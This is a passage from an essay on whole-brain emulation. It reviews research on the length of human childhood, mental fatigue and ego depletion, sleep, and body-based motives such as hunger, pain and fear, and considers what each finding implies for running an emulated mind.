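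The ceiling came from a study of only 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies covering 303 women. Energy use generally kept rising until the end of pregnancy, and in four of the studies the average exceeded the supposed ceiling. Energy use also varied a great deal between groups of women, although the length of pregnancy varied little.

The fetus doesn't seem to need enough energy to reach the limit of the mother's supply either. A baby of average weight needs about 300 kilocalories a day just before birth. Cordey and colleagues calculate that its needs would have to reach about 750 to exceed what the mother could supply, and that it would then weigh about 4.9 kilograms at birth instead of 3.35. Haeusler, one of those colleagues, defends the rival explanation, but the calculation uses the same formula for the fetus's needs as Dunsworth's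 team. The metabolic account still has supporters, and *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* treats the mother's metabolism as one of the limits on pregnancy. The mother's energy supply could affect how large a fetus grows without triggering labour.

### Helpless at birth, slow to grow up

Even if one of these explanations were right about birth, it would not account for the length of childhood. Helplessness at birth and slow growth can each occur without the other. Mice are born blind and hairless but can breed at about two months, while elephant calves can walk within hours but take ten years or more to mature. If human pregnancy lasted 10.7 months, babies would be born less than two months further along in development, with nearly all of childhood still ahead.

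The brain also does not take all of childhood to grow. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* notes that it reaches about its adult volume by the age of six. Synapse density peaks at age two or three, and myelination remains rapid until about ten. An explanation of childhood has to account for the body's slow growth during these years and the long time people need to become competent adults.

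### The brain's demand for glucose

In 2014 the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues proposed that children grow slowly because their brains use so much energy. They combined brain scans of people at different ages to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up from birth to adulthood. The brain's share of the energy the body uses at rest peaked at about two thirds, around the age of five, which is also about when children gain weight most slowly. As the brain's demand fell over the following years, growth sped up again until puberty.

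These figures replaced older estimates, quoted in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, that the brain uses 87% of resting energy at birth and 44% at five. The revision is important for the theory because newborns grow very fast, but they should grow slowest of all if the brain's share were highest at birth.

The match between glucose and growth is striking, but many things change between birth and puberty, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. The energy saved directly by slower growth also seems small. A five-year-old gains about 2 kilograms a year. At 2 to 5 kilocalories per gram of new tissue, this takes 11 to 27 kilocalories a day, compared with the roughly 900 the child uses at rest. Growing slowly would save more by keeping the body small for years, because a small body takes less energy to maintain and move.

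If Kuzawa and colleagues are right, a child's body grows slowly largely because of an evolutionary constraint, but that would not show that the child's mind could mature any faster.

### Childhood as exploration

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 2020 that childhood gives people time to explore. People who try new things usually do worse for a while than if they had stuck with what reliably works, but they may find something better. Children can take this risk because adults feed and protect them.

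The value of exploring depends on how much time is left to use what it reveals. Suppose trying a new way to find food wastes ten days' worth of food and has a one in ten chance of finding a method that brings in 5% more. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 days' worth of food per day, so it takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to make up the loss. The attempt makes sense for a ten-year-old but not for a very old person. If someone else provides the child's food, the attempt is worth even more.

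Gopnik compares development to a method that engineers use to search for good solutions. A program using this method starts with large, nearly random changes and accepts many that make the solution worse, then gradually becomes more selective. If it becomes selective too soon, it settles on the first fairly good solution it finds.

Some experiments support her account. In one, people watched a toy machine light up when someone put certain blocks on it, and had to figure out the rule. When the evidence suggested that only a combination of two blocks worked, four-year-olds were more likely than adults to realize this. Adults tended to assume that each block worked either alone or not at all, which is more often true of real machines. This shows that young children can be more open than adults to unusual explanations, but not that childhood evolved for that reason.

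*Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* compares what babies learn in their helpless first year to the broad training that AI developers give a model before adapting it to particular tasks. On this view, a baby who can't yet do much is still learning a great deal by watching and listening.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Both accounts can be true, since a brain that needs a lot of energy could slow the body's growth while children use the time to learn. *A model for brain life history evolution* combines them in a mathematical model, in which a brain takes energy to grow and run but lets its owner learn skills for obtaining food. With suitable settings, the model produced the main stages of human life and an adult brain of about the right size for ancient humans. Because it needs both the brain's energy use and learning to produce these results, it cannot show which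 matters more.

They do make different predictions, however:

| Test | If energy sets the length of childhood | If learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Measure brain glucose and growth repeatedly in the same children | Those whose brains use more at a given age grow more slowly at that age | No particular relationship |
| Give young animals of a slow-growing species much more food | They mature sooner and are equally skilled | They may grow sooner, but early maturity leaves them less skilled |
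| Compare species whose brains use a similar share of energy | Childhoods of similar length | Longer childhoods where food is harder to learn to obtain |
| Give young animals plenty of food but little variety of experience | Little harm to adult skills | Lasting harm |

History provides a rough version of the second test. Girls in Europe now have their first period several years earlier than in the mid-nineteenth century, probably in large part because of better food and less disease. Energy evidently limits how fast the body matures. But schooling also changed enormously over that time, so nobody can tell whether earlier puberty itself made people learn less.

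Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, argues for a third possibility, that people evolved longer lives and slower development for other reasons, and larger brains followed because mammals that develop for longer grow larger brains. Childhood would then not have evolved to make learning possible, although children could still have come to depend on learning.

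### Scanning an adult or raising an infant

An emulation made from a scan of an adult brain already has the results of a childhood, so there is no childhood left to shorten. Someone might instead want to restore part of a child's ability to learn, for example to learn a new language with a native accent. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso's team restored some of the flexibility of a young visual system in adult rats by dissolving a mesh of molecules around the neurons. An operator could imitate this in software, but synapses that become easier to change may also lose what they already store.

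An emulated infant would be much harder to build. Its builders would need to model how a brain grows, including where axons go, when myelin forms and which synapses disappear, and a scan of one moment cannot show these rules. If they succeeded, they would have to decide how fast to run the child and how much experience to provide. These are separate decisions:

| How the child grows up | Calendar time | Experienced time |
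|---|---|---|
| At ordinary speed | 18 years | 18 years |
| Ten times faster, in a world that runs equally fast | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Ten times faster, except for four hours of each experienced day with ordinary people | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| At ordinary speed, but declared an adult halfway | 9 years | 9 years |

As with a uniform speed-up of an adult, the second child has the same thoughts and lessons as the first, in less calendar time. In the third case, the emulation slows to ordinary speed whenever it is with people. If a fraction *c* of an experienced childhood of *T* years takes place at ordinary speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the calendar time is

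*T[c + (1 − c)/s]*.

If an emulated child spent four hours of each day with human carers at normal speed and the other 20 hours running ten times faster, each of its days would take six hours, and 18 years of childhood would take 18 × (1/6 + 1/12) = 4.5 years. Even an infinitely fast computer could not reduce this below three years, because the hours with carers would still pass at normal speed. Carers would have to be present for four of every six hours, so they would need to work in shifts around the clock. Emulated carers who ran at the child's speed would avoid the problem.

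Running only the child faster to save calendar time would be a serious mistake. At ten times normal speed, ordinary speech would sound as drawn out to the child as to a sped-up adult, but the child would also have to learn the language from it. If the brain learns the sounds of a language most easily during its first year, that year would last about five weeks on the calendar, and the child would hear only a tenth of the usual amount of conversation before the critical period began to close.

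How well someone learns depends on how much evidence they get, however quickly it arrives. Take the two fishing spots from the discussion of noise, which give a catch on 60% and 80% of visits. A learner who tries each spot once and then always goes to the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie, picks the worse spot 40% of the time. With ten visits to each spot the figure is about 16%, and with forty it is about 2%. Running the learner and the lake ten times faster doesn't change these figures, but stopping the visits early makes the learner more likely to choose the worse spot.

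### Closing critical periods early

An operator might also keep all 18 years but end the critical periods sooner, so that the child's abilities become stable earlier. The risk depends on what the child has experienced by then. If one eye of a kitten stays closed during the critical period, the visual cortex largely stops responding to that eye, even after it opens. Closing an adult cat's eye has little effect on the cortex. Ending a critical period early could therefore fix a poor arrangement in place.

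Other changes could alter the timing by accident. In 2000 Michela Fagiolini and Takao Hensch gave young mice a drug that strengthens inhibition, and the critical period for vision began early. In mice with unusually weak inhibition, it didn't begin until they received such a drug. An operator who weakened inhibition in an emulated infant to raise its firing rates might therefore delay a stage of development.

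Removing the molecules that end critical periods may not solve the problem, because early experience can have lasting effects without those molecules. In 2019 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported that artificial networks trained first on blurred pictures remained worse at recognising sharp ones, even after much more training. The same blurring did much less harm if it came later. The networks had nothing designed to end a critical period, so the early training had evidently left connections that later training could not fully correct.

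The slow growth of the body would be the easiest part of an emulated child's development to change. A simulated body needs no food, so it could reach adult size at any age. Its size would still affect what the child learned, since children learn to move with limbs of a certain length, and adults treat a small child differently from a large one. Shortening the childhood that the child experiences would be riskier, even if learning had nothing to do with why childhood became so long. Humans have had long childhoods for a very long time, and the order and pace of the brain's critical periods may now depend on them. The most direct test would be to raise several copies of one emulated infant with childhoods of different lengths, but each copy would be a child who might grow up impaired. Researchers would first need to learn as much as they could from animals and artificial networks.

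## Mental fatigue and sleep

After a few hours of hard mental work, most people want to stop, even if they have just eaten. If they tire because thinking uses up fuel, an emulation with a reliable electricity supply could work indefinitely, but if fatigue has another cause, removing it might do harm. The same question arises about sleep, though the evidence that brains need sleep is much stronger.

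### Effort, performance and sleepiness

"Mental fatigue" can mean that a task feels harder, that someone does it worse, or that they are sleepy. These don't always occur together. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a critical review, points out that frontal lobe activity can rise during a long task, apparently to compensate, before speed or accuracy falls, so someone can be getting tired while still performing well.

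The feeling of effort differs from the feeling of discomfort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while they did a demanding memory task. Their effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on, while their discomfort ratings tended to rise. Only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to repeat the task.

Sleepiness depends mainly on the time of day and how long a person has been awake, and it is a poor guide to performance. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen's team limited people to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, their attention was as poor as after one or two nights without sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy.

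### The depletion account

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource. Someone who has just resisted a temptation should do worse on the next task that needs self-control, an effect they called ego depletion. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot's team identified the resource as glucose. In their experiments, people who had controlled their attention during a video had less glucose in their blood afterwards, and those who then drank lemonade with sugar did better on the next task than those whose lemonade contained an artificial sweetener. If this account is right, an emulation whose simulated glucose never runs low should not tire.

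Psychologists measure ego depletion by *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their earlier analysis of published experiments found a *d* of 0.62, which means the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 73% of the comparison group. But small studies with striking results are easier to publish, and when another team corrected for this, the effect was close to zero.

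Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, criticised the task used to tire participants, in which they picked out certain "e"s. In the original version, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit. The replication left out the first stage, so its task may not have required much self-control.

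Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tried to meet such objections in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) by asking specialists to suggest the tasks. In 20 laboratories, researchers had people cross out letters under easy or difficult rules, then timed how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In the other 16, people wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimates. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) used two computer tasks that require people to override an automatic response.

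| Replication | Laboratories | People | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by Hagger, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

The first two effects were not statistically significant. The third was, and it rose to 0.16 without participants who might have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules they had set in advance. Their result was four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.3. With everyone included, *d* was a statistically significant 0.08. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the experiment doesn't settle the matter. But a *d* of 0.1 would put the average depleted person below only 54% of the comparison group, so any effect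 of such brief tasks is probably small. The replications are weak evidence about the effects of a full day of hard work.

### How much energy hard thinking takes

Another problem with the glucose explanation is that demanding tasks use little extra energy. In 2002 the neuroscientists Marcus Raichle and Debra Gusnard estimated that such tasks often raise the brain's energy use by less than 5%, and a 2025 review by Sharna Jamadar's team put the increase at about 5%. For a brain that runs on 17 watts, 5% is an extra 0.85 watts, or about 0.7 kilocalories an hour, so a teaspoon of sugar would supply the extra energy for about 22 hours.

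The increase can be larger in one part of the brain, but that doesn't explain mental fatigue either. Vivid images sharply raise glucose use in the visual cortex, yet people can look at the world all day without needing a rest. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) likewise object in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* that a general shortage of energy would not explain why self-control tires people and vision does not.

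In 2012 Daniel Molden's team measured blood glucose more precisely and found that exerting self-control did not lower it. Their participants also did better after rinsing their mouths with sugar solution and spitting it out, which supplied no useful fuel. The taste may have made them more willing to continue.

The 2021 chapter by Bostrom and colleagues still relies on the older evidence, reporting that short mental efforts lower blood glucose by about 5% and that extra glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. The ego-depletion replications tested neither claim. But an adult's blood contains about 4.5 grams of glucose, so a 5% fall is roughly 0.9 kilocalories. That is about five times the extra energy the brain would use in a quarter of an hour of mental effort, so most of any such fall must have another cause. Mental fatigue would also have saved our ancestors very little food, so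 the fact that food is now plentiful is a weak answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge for increasing mental energy.

### Effort as the cost of not doing something else

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, published by Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues in 2013, proposed that the feeling of mental effort reflects the brain's estimate of an opportunity cost, rather than a resource running out. The brain's mechanisms for planning and concentration can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up the next best use, which is the opportunity cost. On this account, the feeling of effort encourages people to switch when something else would be more worthwhile.

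Suppose someone is writing a report that is worth 10 points an hour. They also have to prepare for a meeting, which is worth 4 points an hour at first and 2 more with each hour that passes, because the meeting is getting closer. After *t* hours, the advantage of continuing with the report is

*10 − (4 + 2t) = 6 − 2t*.

Suppose a person has six hours to divide between writing a report and preparing for another task. Writing earns 10 points an hour, while the value of preparing rises steadily from 4 points an hour at the start of the six hours to 16 at the end. Writing earns more than preparing for the first three hours, so that is the best time to switch. Switching then earns 69 points in total, while doing either one the whole time earns 60. Energy doesn't appear in the calculation, so free electricity would not change the best time to switch. If the report were worth 14 points an hour, the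 best time would be after five hours. This effect of a higher reward fits the finding that tired people often perform better when someone offers them more money.

The alternative to a task can be daydreaming rather than useful work. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, explains that daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding. A hard task leaves less room for it than an easy one, so the hard task should feel more effortful.

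Wiehler and colleagues raise two objections to the idea that fatigue directs people to other opportunities. First, the brain could switch activities when there is a good reason to, without creating a feeling of fatigue. Second, in burnout and depression, fatigue keeps people from enjoying those opportunities. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a useful signal can malfunction. The first is harder to answer, though the feeling may be part of how the brain compares very different activities. *When do we experience effort?* rejects accounts based on costs, but credits them with explaining mental and physical effort in the same way.

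### By-products of a day's work

A third possibility is that hard thinking leaves behind something the brain has to clear away. Wiehler and colleagues tested this by having 40 people respond to letters on a screen for more than six hours. The 24 people in the hard group changed rules 12 times in every 24 letters, or compared each letter with the one three places earlier. The other 16 changed rules only once in every 24 letters, or compared each letter with the one just before it.

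Accuracy stayed above 80% in both groups, and both reported about the same increase in fatigue. The groups differed in their choices about money. Participants could have €50 later or after more effort, or a smaller amount sooner or with less effort. As the day went on, the hard group increasingly chose the smaller amount, but their choices between safe and risky lotteries did not change in this way. Their pupils also widened less during the decisions, a sign that they were putting less effort into them.

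By the end of the day, the group given hard tasks had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region needed for cognitive control. Glutamate levels in the visual cortex did not differ between the groups. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that glutamate outside the cells could disturb signalling, so the brain keeps the level down by making further use of the region more effortful.

The glutamate evidence is less direct than this suggests. Glutamate levels fell in the easy group, which the researchers had not expected, and did not rise in the hard group. A separate measure of how freely glutamate and a related molecule diffused did rise in the hard group, perhaps because more glutamate was outside the cells. People with larger rises tended to shift their choices more (a correlation of 0.43), but the experiment could not show that glutamate caused the shift. Möller (2022), in *Considerations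 on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, also asks how well the idea of glutamate buildup fits with how glutamate moves into and out of cells. Nearly all glutamate is inside cells, so a scan that measures the total can easily miss a change outside them.

Later studies have strengthened the case that hard thinking leaves some physical trace, but they haven't identified it. In 2024 an Italian team gave people 45 minutes of tasks requiring self-control. Afterward, the participants showed sleep-like slow waves in their frontal lobes while awake and cooperated less in games played for money. In 2025 Vikram Chib's team at Johns Hopkins University found that repeated memory tasks made people less willing to take on more mental effort for pay. The team linked this change to the lateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, which helps sense the body's state.

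*Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* proposes that the brain's control of the ions around its neurons is involved in mental fatigue. It cites evidence that brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. A by-product of mental work explains this slow recovery more easily than an opportunity cost, which should disappear when the task ends. Both accounts could be right if the by-product counts against the current task when the brain compares that task with other activities.

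### What each account predicts for an emulation

To remove every shortage of energy, an operator would have to supply enough electricity and also keep the simulated neurons' fuel at a constant level. The accounts then make different predictions:

| Cause of fatigue | Unlimited power and fuel | Return to a rested saved state | Suppressed fatigue signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel runs low | No fatigue | Rested until fuel runs low again | Performance fails without warning |
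| Other tasks become more valuable | Fatigue as before | Rested, but soon reluctant if the other tasks are still waiting | Performance stays good, but work continues too long |
| A by-product builds up | Fatigue as before, if the model includes the by-product | Rested until it builds up again | The by-product keeps building up and may disturb the neurons |

Restoring an emulation to a saved state would probably make it feel rested whichever account is right, so it is a poor test of them. Restoring also erases everything the emulation has learned since the save. An emulated lawyer restored every evening to that morning's state would be rested but would not remember the documents read that day.

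A partial reset would be more informative. The operator could return the simulated glutamate and ions to their morning levels but keep the day's changes in the synapses. If the fatigue disappeared, a by-product probably caused it. If the emulation still wanted to stop, the cause was more likely something it had learned about the task or its alternatives. Another test would be to build an emulation from a simple spiking model, which has no glutamate to accumulate. If it still tired of long tasks, the by-product account could not explain why.

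A computer also changes opportunity costs, since an operator can run a second copy. One copy could write the report for six hours while the other prepared for the meeting, earning 120 points in total with twice the hardware. The first copy might still feel reluctant, because its brain learned to estimate what a task makes it give up when it could do only one thing at a time. Some of its fatigue would then be a constraint artifact, caused by having had only one brain rather than by a shortage of food. Copying doesn't help with everything a person gives up, since someone who would rather be at dinner with friends gains little if a copy goes instead.

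### Working without a fatigue signal

Suppose an emulation is trying to prove a mathematical conjecture that has a 50% chance of being provable. If it is, each hour of work has a 20% chance of finding the proof. A proof is worth 50 points, and other work pays 2 points an hour. The first hour is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 5 points, so trying makes sense. But each failure makes it less likely that a proof exists. After *t* hours without success, the probability is

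*0.8^t / (0.8^t + 1)*.

After seven hours it is about 17%, and the emulation should stop, because the next hour is worth only 1.7 points and other work would earn 2. Without any growing reluctance, it might continue for another hundred hours, giving up 200 points of other work for an expected gain of less than 9. An emulation running ten times faster than a person could lose those hundred hours overnight, before anyone checked on it.

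The emulation could still reason its way to the same decision, but people don't usually calculate when to give up. Someone who never felt like stopping would have to remember to ask whether they should. A test could easily miss this problem. Vohs and colleagues, for example, gave people unsolvable puzzles and counted persistence as successful self-control, so suppressing fatigue would look like an improvement by their measure.

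Some people who use amphetamines or take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease spend hours sorting objects or dismantling gadgets for no purpose, a rough parallel to what an emulated person without fatigue might do. These drugs do much more than reduce fatigue, so the cases show only that a brain can become absorbed in worthless work. A modest reduction in fatigue that the emulated person could reverse would be safer than suppressing it completely. An operator should measure how soon the person abandons hopeless tasks as well as how long they persist with useful ones.

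### Why sleep is different

Sleep saves only a little energy. A person who stays awake in bed all night uses about 7% more energy over 24 hours (around 130 kilocalories) than one who sleeps. That seems a small benefit given the danger of lying unconscious for eight hours among predators. Bostrom and colleagues were right to be more cautious about sleep than about mental energy, because several experiments suggest that sleep does something for the brain that rest does not.

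One function of sleep is memory consolidation, which makes new memories more lasting. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded neurons in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. Neurons that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau's team used electrical stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which this replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other moments.

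Replay may also protect old memories. Mixing old experiences with new ones lets a network adjust its connections to suit both, which reduces catastrophic forgetting. In 2022 Maxim Bazhenov's team gave artificial networks sleep-like periods in which noise triggered activity and a local learning rule changed the connections. The networks recovered some of the skills that new training had damaged. Since they had no body that needed to save food or remove waste, a digital brain would probably benefit from sleep in this way too.

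### Synapses that shrink overnight

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, and that sleep weakens them again. In 2017 their team measured nearly 7,000 synapses in mice. The area of contact between the neurons at each synapse was about 18% smaller after sleep than after a similar time awake, but roughly the largest fifth of synapses hardly changed.

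The contacts would have to grow by about 22% during the day to undo an 18% reduction. If their strength grew in proportion and nothing reduced it, a few days without sleep could make the network unstable. In the earlier example where each spike set off 0.8 others, strengthening the excitatory synapses by 25% made activity grow without limit. A real brain has other ways to limit activity, but lost sleep makes seizures more likely in people with epilepsy.

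Nobody yet knows a rule for adjusting synapses that would replace sleep. A computer could quickly multiply the strength of every synapse by 0.82 each night, but that would weaken the large synapses that sleep spares, which may hold the most important memories. It would also fail to strengthen any synapses that need to get stronger. Sleep evidently does more than weaken synapses. In 2014 Wen-Biao Gan's team found that mice grew new synaptic connections during sleep after learning to run on a rotating rod, and grew fewer if they were kept awake.

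### Clearing waste

Living cells produce waste, including proteins that can form harmful clumps. In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard's team reported that the spaces between brain cells widened in sleeping mice and that waste drained away faster. But in 2024 a team at Imperial College London found that a dye left the brain more slowly during sleep. The dispute matters much less for emulations than for people, because emulations have no damaged proteins unless their builders include them.

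Glutamate could be an exception. Wiehler and colleagues cite evidence that its concentration falls during sleep, and suggest that this helps people recover from mental fatigue. An emulation that included the build-up of glutamate would need to reverse it, but the operator could do this by editing the level directly. Waste clearance is therefore the easiest function of sleep to replace. An operator who abolished sleep because waste clearance was no longer needed would also remove replay and the overnight adjustment of synapses.

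### Sleeping faster

An emulation can avoid most of the time lost to sleep without changing how it sleeps. A sleeping person doesn't need to talk to anyone, so an operator could run the emulation at normal speed while it is awake and ten times faster while it sleeps. Eight hours of sleep would take 48 minutes. A cycle of 16 hours awake and eight asleep would take 16.8 hours of real time, and the emulation would be awake for almost 23 of every 24 hours.

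Because the speed-up is uniform, the brain's internal timing would stay the same. The main inconvenience is that each cycle would end about seven hours earlier by the outside clock, so the emulation would need simulated daylight that matched its own day. To shorten the experienced sleep as well, an operator would have to replace sleep's functions one at a time, checking after each change that the emulation still remembered what it had learned the day before and that its firing rates were not rising.

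## Motives that come from having a vulnerable body

Hunger makes people eat, and fear keeps them away from cliff edges. An emulation can't starve or break a leg, but it would start with both motives, because they are part of the brain its builders copied. How long the motives lasted would depend partly on how much they rely on ongoing signals from a body.

### The threats behind the motives

| Motive | Threat it answered | What is left of the threat in a computer |
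|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Starvation | Loss of electricity, which eating does nothing to prevent |
| Pain | Further damage to an injured part | None for a simulated body, some for a robot body |
| Fear of injury | Falls, predators, violent people | Loss of everything since the last backup |
| Disgust | Infection from spoiled food, waste and sick people | Malicious software, which has no smell |
| Sickness behaviour | Death from an infection already in the body | None |
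| Wish for protection and company | Facing the other threats alone | Dependence on whoever runs the hardware |

Sickness behaviour is the loss of appetite, tiredness and withdrawal that people experience during an illness such as flu. Immune molecules trigger it, and it probably saves energy for fighting the infection. In 2010 Naomi Eisenberger's team gave 39 volunteers either a placebo or a bacterial molecule that causes brief inflammation. Those who got the molecule felt more cut off from other people. An emulation without simulated immune molecules would never feel this way. But if the builders scanned someone who had flu and kept the immune molecules in the simulated blood at that day's levels, the emulation might always feel ill.

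Fear is sensitive because a missed danger used to cost so much more than a false alarm. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares it to a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast. If a false alarm costs *c* and an unavoided injury costs *h*, reacting is worthwhile when the probability of injury is greater than

*c/h*.

If reacting to a danger takes 1 unit of effort (*c*) and failing to react does 1,000 units of harm (*h*), people should react to any danger with a probability above 0.1%. If a backup reduces the harm to 20, the threshold rises to 5%, and a brain that still reacts at 0.1% wastes a lot of effort on unlikely dangers. The harm falls this far only when the danger leaves the backup intact. In those cases, fear of injury looks like a product of evolutionary constraints.

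### Interoception and a simulated body

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing, fullness and temperature. The signals travel along nerves and in the blood. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* mentions a heartbeat perception task and a test that involves drinking water as ways to measure how well people sense them.

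A brain emulation needs some source for these signals. Its builders could simulate the organs in detail, or just send the brain the signals a healthy body would produce. An operator could then keep, alter or remove any signal.

Removing a bodily signal does not always remove the motive it regulates. Children born without working leptin, the hormone that tells the brain how much fat the body has stored, are constantly hungry even when they are very overweight. An emulation with no leptin in its simulated blood might also feel ravenous. To remove its hunger, the operator would have to supply the signals of a well-fed body.

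Altering pain to keep its information but remove its unpleasantness could cause problems. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier's team described six patients with brain damage who experienced pain in roughly this way. They recognised pain but didn't seem to mind it, and they often failed to pull away from whatever was hurting them. The unpleasantness is evidently a large part of what makes people protect themselves.

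Disgust also depends partly on the body. In 2021 Camilla Nord's team gave 25 people a drug that steadies the stomach's rhythm on one day and a placebo on another. People normally keep looking away from disgusting pictures however often they see them. After being paid to look at the pictures for a while, the participants looked away less on the drug than on the placebo. The effect was modest, so an emulation with a permanently calm stomach would probably still feel disgust, though perhaps less.

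### Whether motives fade or last

One view is that motives fade once the bodily signals stop, because those signals make food rewarding or injury unpleasant. The other is that motives persist, because a lifetime of experience has stored them in the brain as values and habits that no longer need the signals.

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a simple model of learning in which an action is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its ideal state. Suppose the ideal energy level is 100 and the drive to eat is the square of the distance from it. At a level of 80, the drive is 400. A meal that raises the level to 95 reduces the drive to 25, and the reward is the difference, 375. If an operator holds an emulation's energy level at 100 whatever it eats, the reward for eating is zero.

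The emulation would not lose interest in food immediately, because it would still remember food as rewarding. If each meal moves the remembered value a tenth of the way towards the actual reward, then after *n* meals the share that remains is

*0.9^n*.

About half is left after seven meals and a tenth after 22. People also enjoy the taste of food, so an emulation might keep eating for pleasure.

Fears could last much longer, because people who avoid something never find out that it has become harmless. In 1953 Richard Solomon's team trained dogs to jump over a barrier to avoid a shock. After the team turned the shocks off, many dogs kept jumping for 200 trials or more. An emulated person afraid of heights might avoid simulated cliffs for centuries.

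The effect of changing the brain itself is much harder to predict, as an experiment on hunger shows. In 2005 Richard Palmiter's team killed a small group of neurons that promote eating. Adult mice stopped eating within days, although they had food, but newborn mice that lost the same neurons grew up eating almost normally. Four years later the team found that the adults had stopped because these neurons no longer inhibited another region, which suppresses appetite when it is too active. A drug that temporarily replaced the inhibition kept the mice alive until their brains adjusted, and they then ate without it. The newborns' brains could still develop without the neurons that the adults' brains had come to depend on. People who have lacked a motive since birth may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if an adult emulation lost it.

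### People who cannot feel pain

In 2006 Geoffrey Woods's team traced one form of inability to feel pain to mutations in the gene SCN9A. *Abstractions (2006)*, a column in *Nature*, describes the six people from northern Pakistan in whom the team found these mutations. The search began with a boy who performed in the street by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him. He must have known that knives cut, but knowing this didn't protect him as pain would have.

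The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes another boy, with a different mutation, who bit off part of his tongue without crying and had a skull fracture that nobody had noticed. A simulated tongue would not be harmed, so the emulation would lose less by not feeling pain. It might still need pain to control a robot body, or to remember that other people's bodies are fragile.

Two studies by Nicolas Danziger's team, each with about a dozen patients, tested whether people who have hardly ever felt pain can understand it in others. In *Is pain the price of empathy? (2006)*, the patients rated written or spoken descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries that didn't show how the injured person reacted, they rated the pain lower, their ratings varied more, and they felt less upset.

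Patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but the researchers didn't find this link in the comparison group. In the second study, from 2009, researchers scanned people's brains while they watched others in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, two regions that respond to observed pain were active in both groups. The Psychologist reports that patients with higher empathy scores also had more activity in regions people use to take someone else's perspective. These patients may have used perspective-taking to infer pain they could not feel themselves.

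This supports the view that compassion can exist without the bodily experience of pain, although it may miss injuries that nobody reacts to. But the patients had always lived without pain, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that their brains had adapted. In that study, hypnosis dulled pain in people who could normally feel it, and their brains then responded less to pain in others. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* found no such effect when a fake painkilling gel dulled pain in the right hands of 45 people. They felt as much empathy for injured right hands as for injured left ones.

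An emulation that stopped feeling pain in adulthood would have an advantage over Danziger's patients because it would remember what pain was like. Both experiments were too short to show whether those memories would still motivate it after 50 years.

### Fear without an amygdala

A patient known as S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps trigger fear. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. For years she had told researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a pet shop to see what she would do (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011).

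In a pet shop, S.M. held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although the shop assistant kept warning her that they could bite. She told the researchers she was curious. At a haunted house, she led the group, laughed at the actors playing monsters and startled one of them by poking its head. She reported feeling other emotions normally, both during films and in a diary she kept for three months.

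She still said she disliked snakes, but this had almost no effect on what she did. That counts against the idea that a stored opinion is enough to sustain a motive. Her life also shows how fear protects people. She had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She lived in a dangerous area, but Feinstein and colleagues think that her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them contributed to these incidents.

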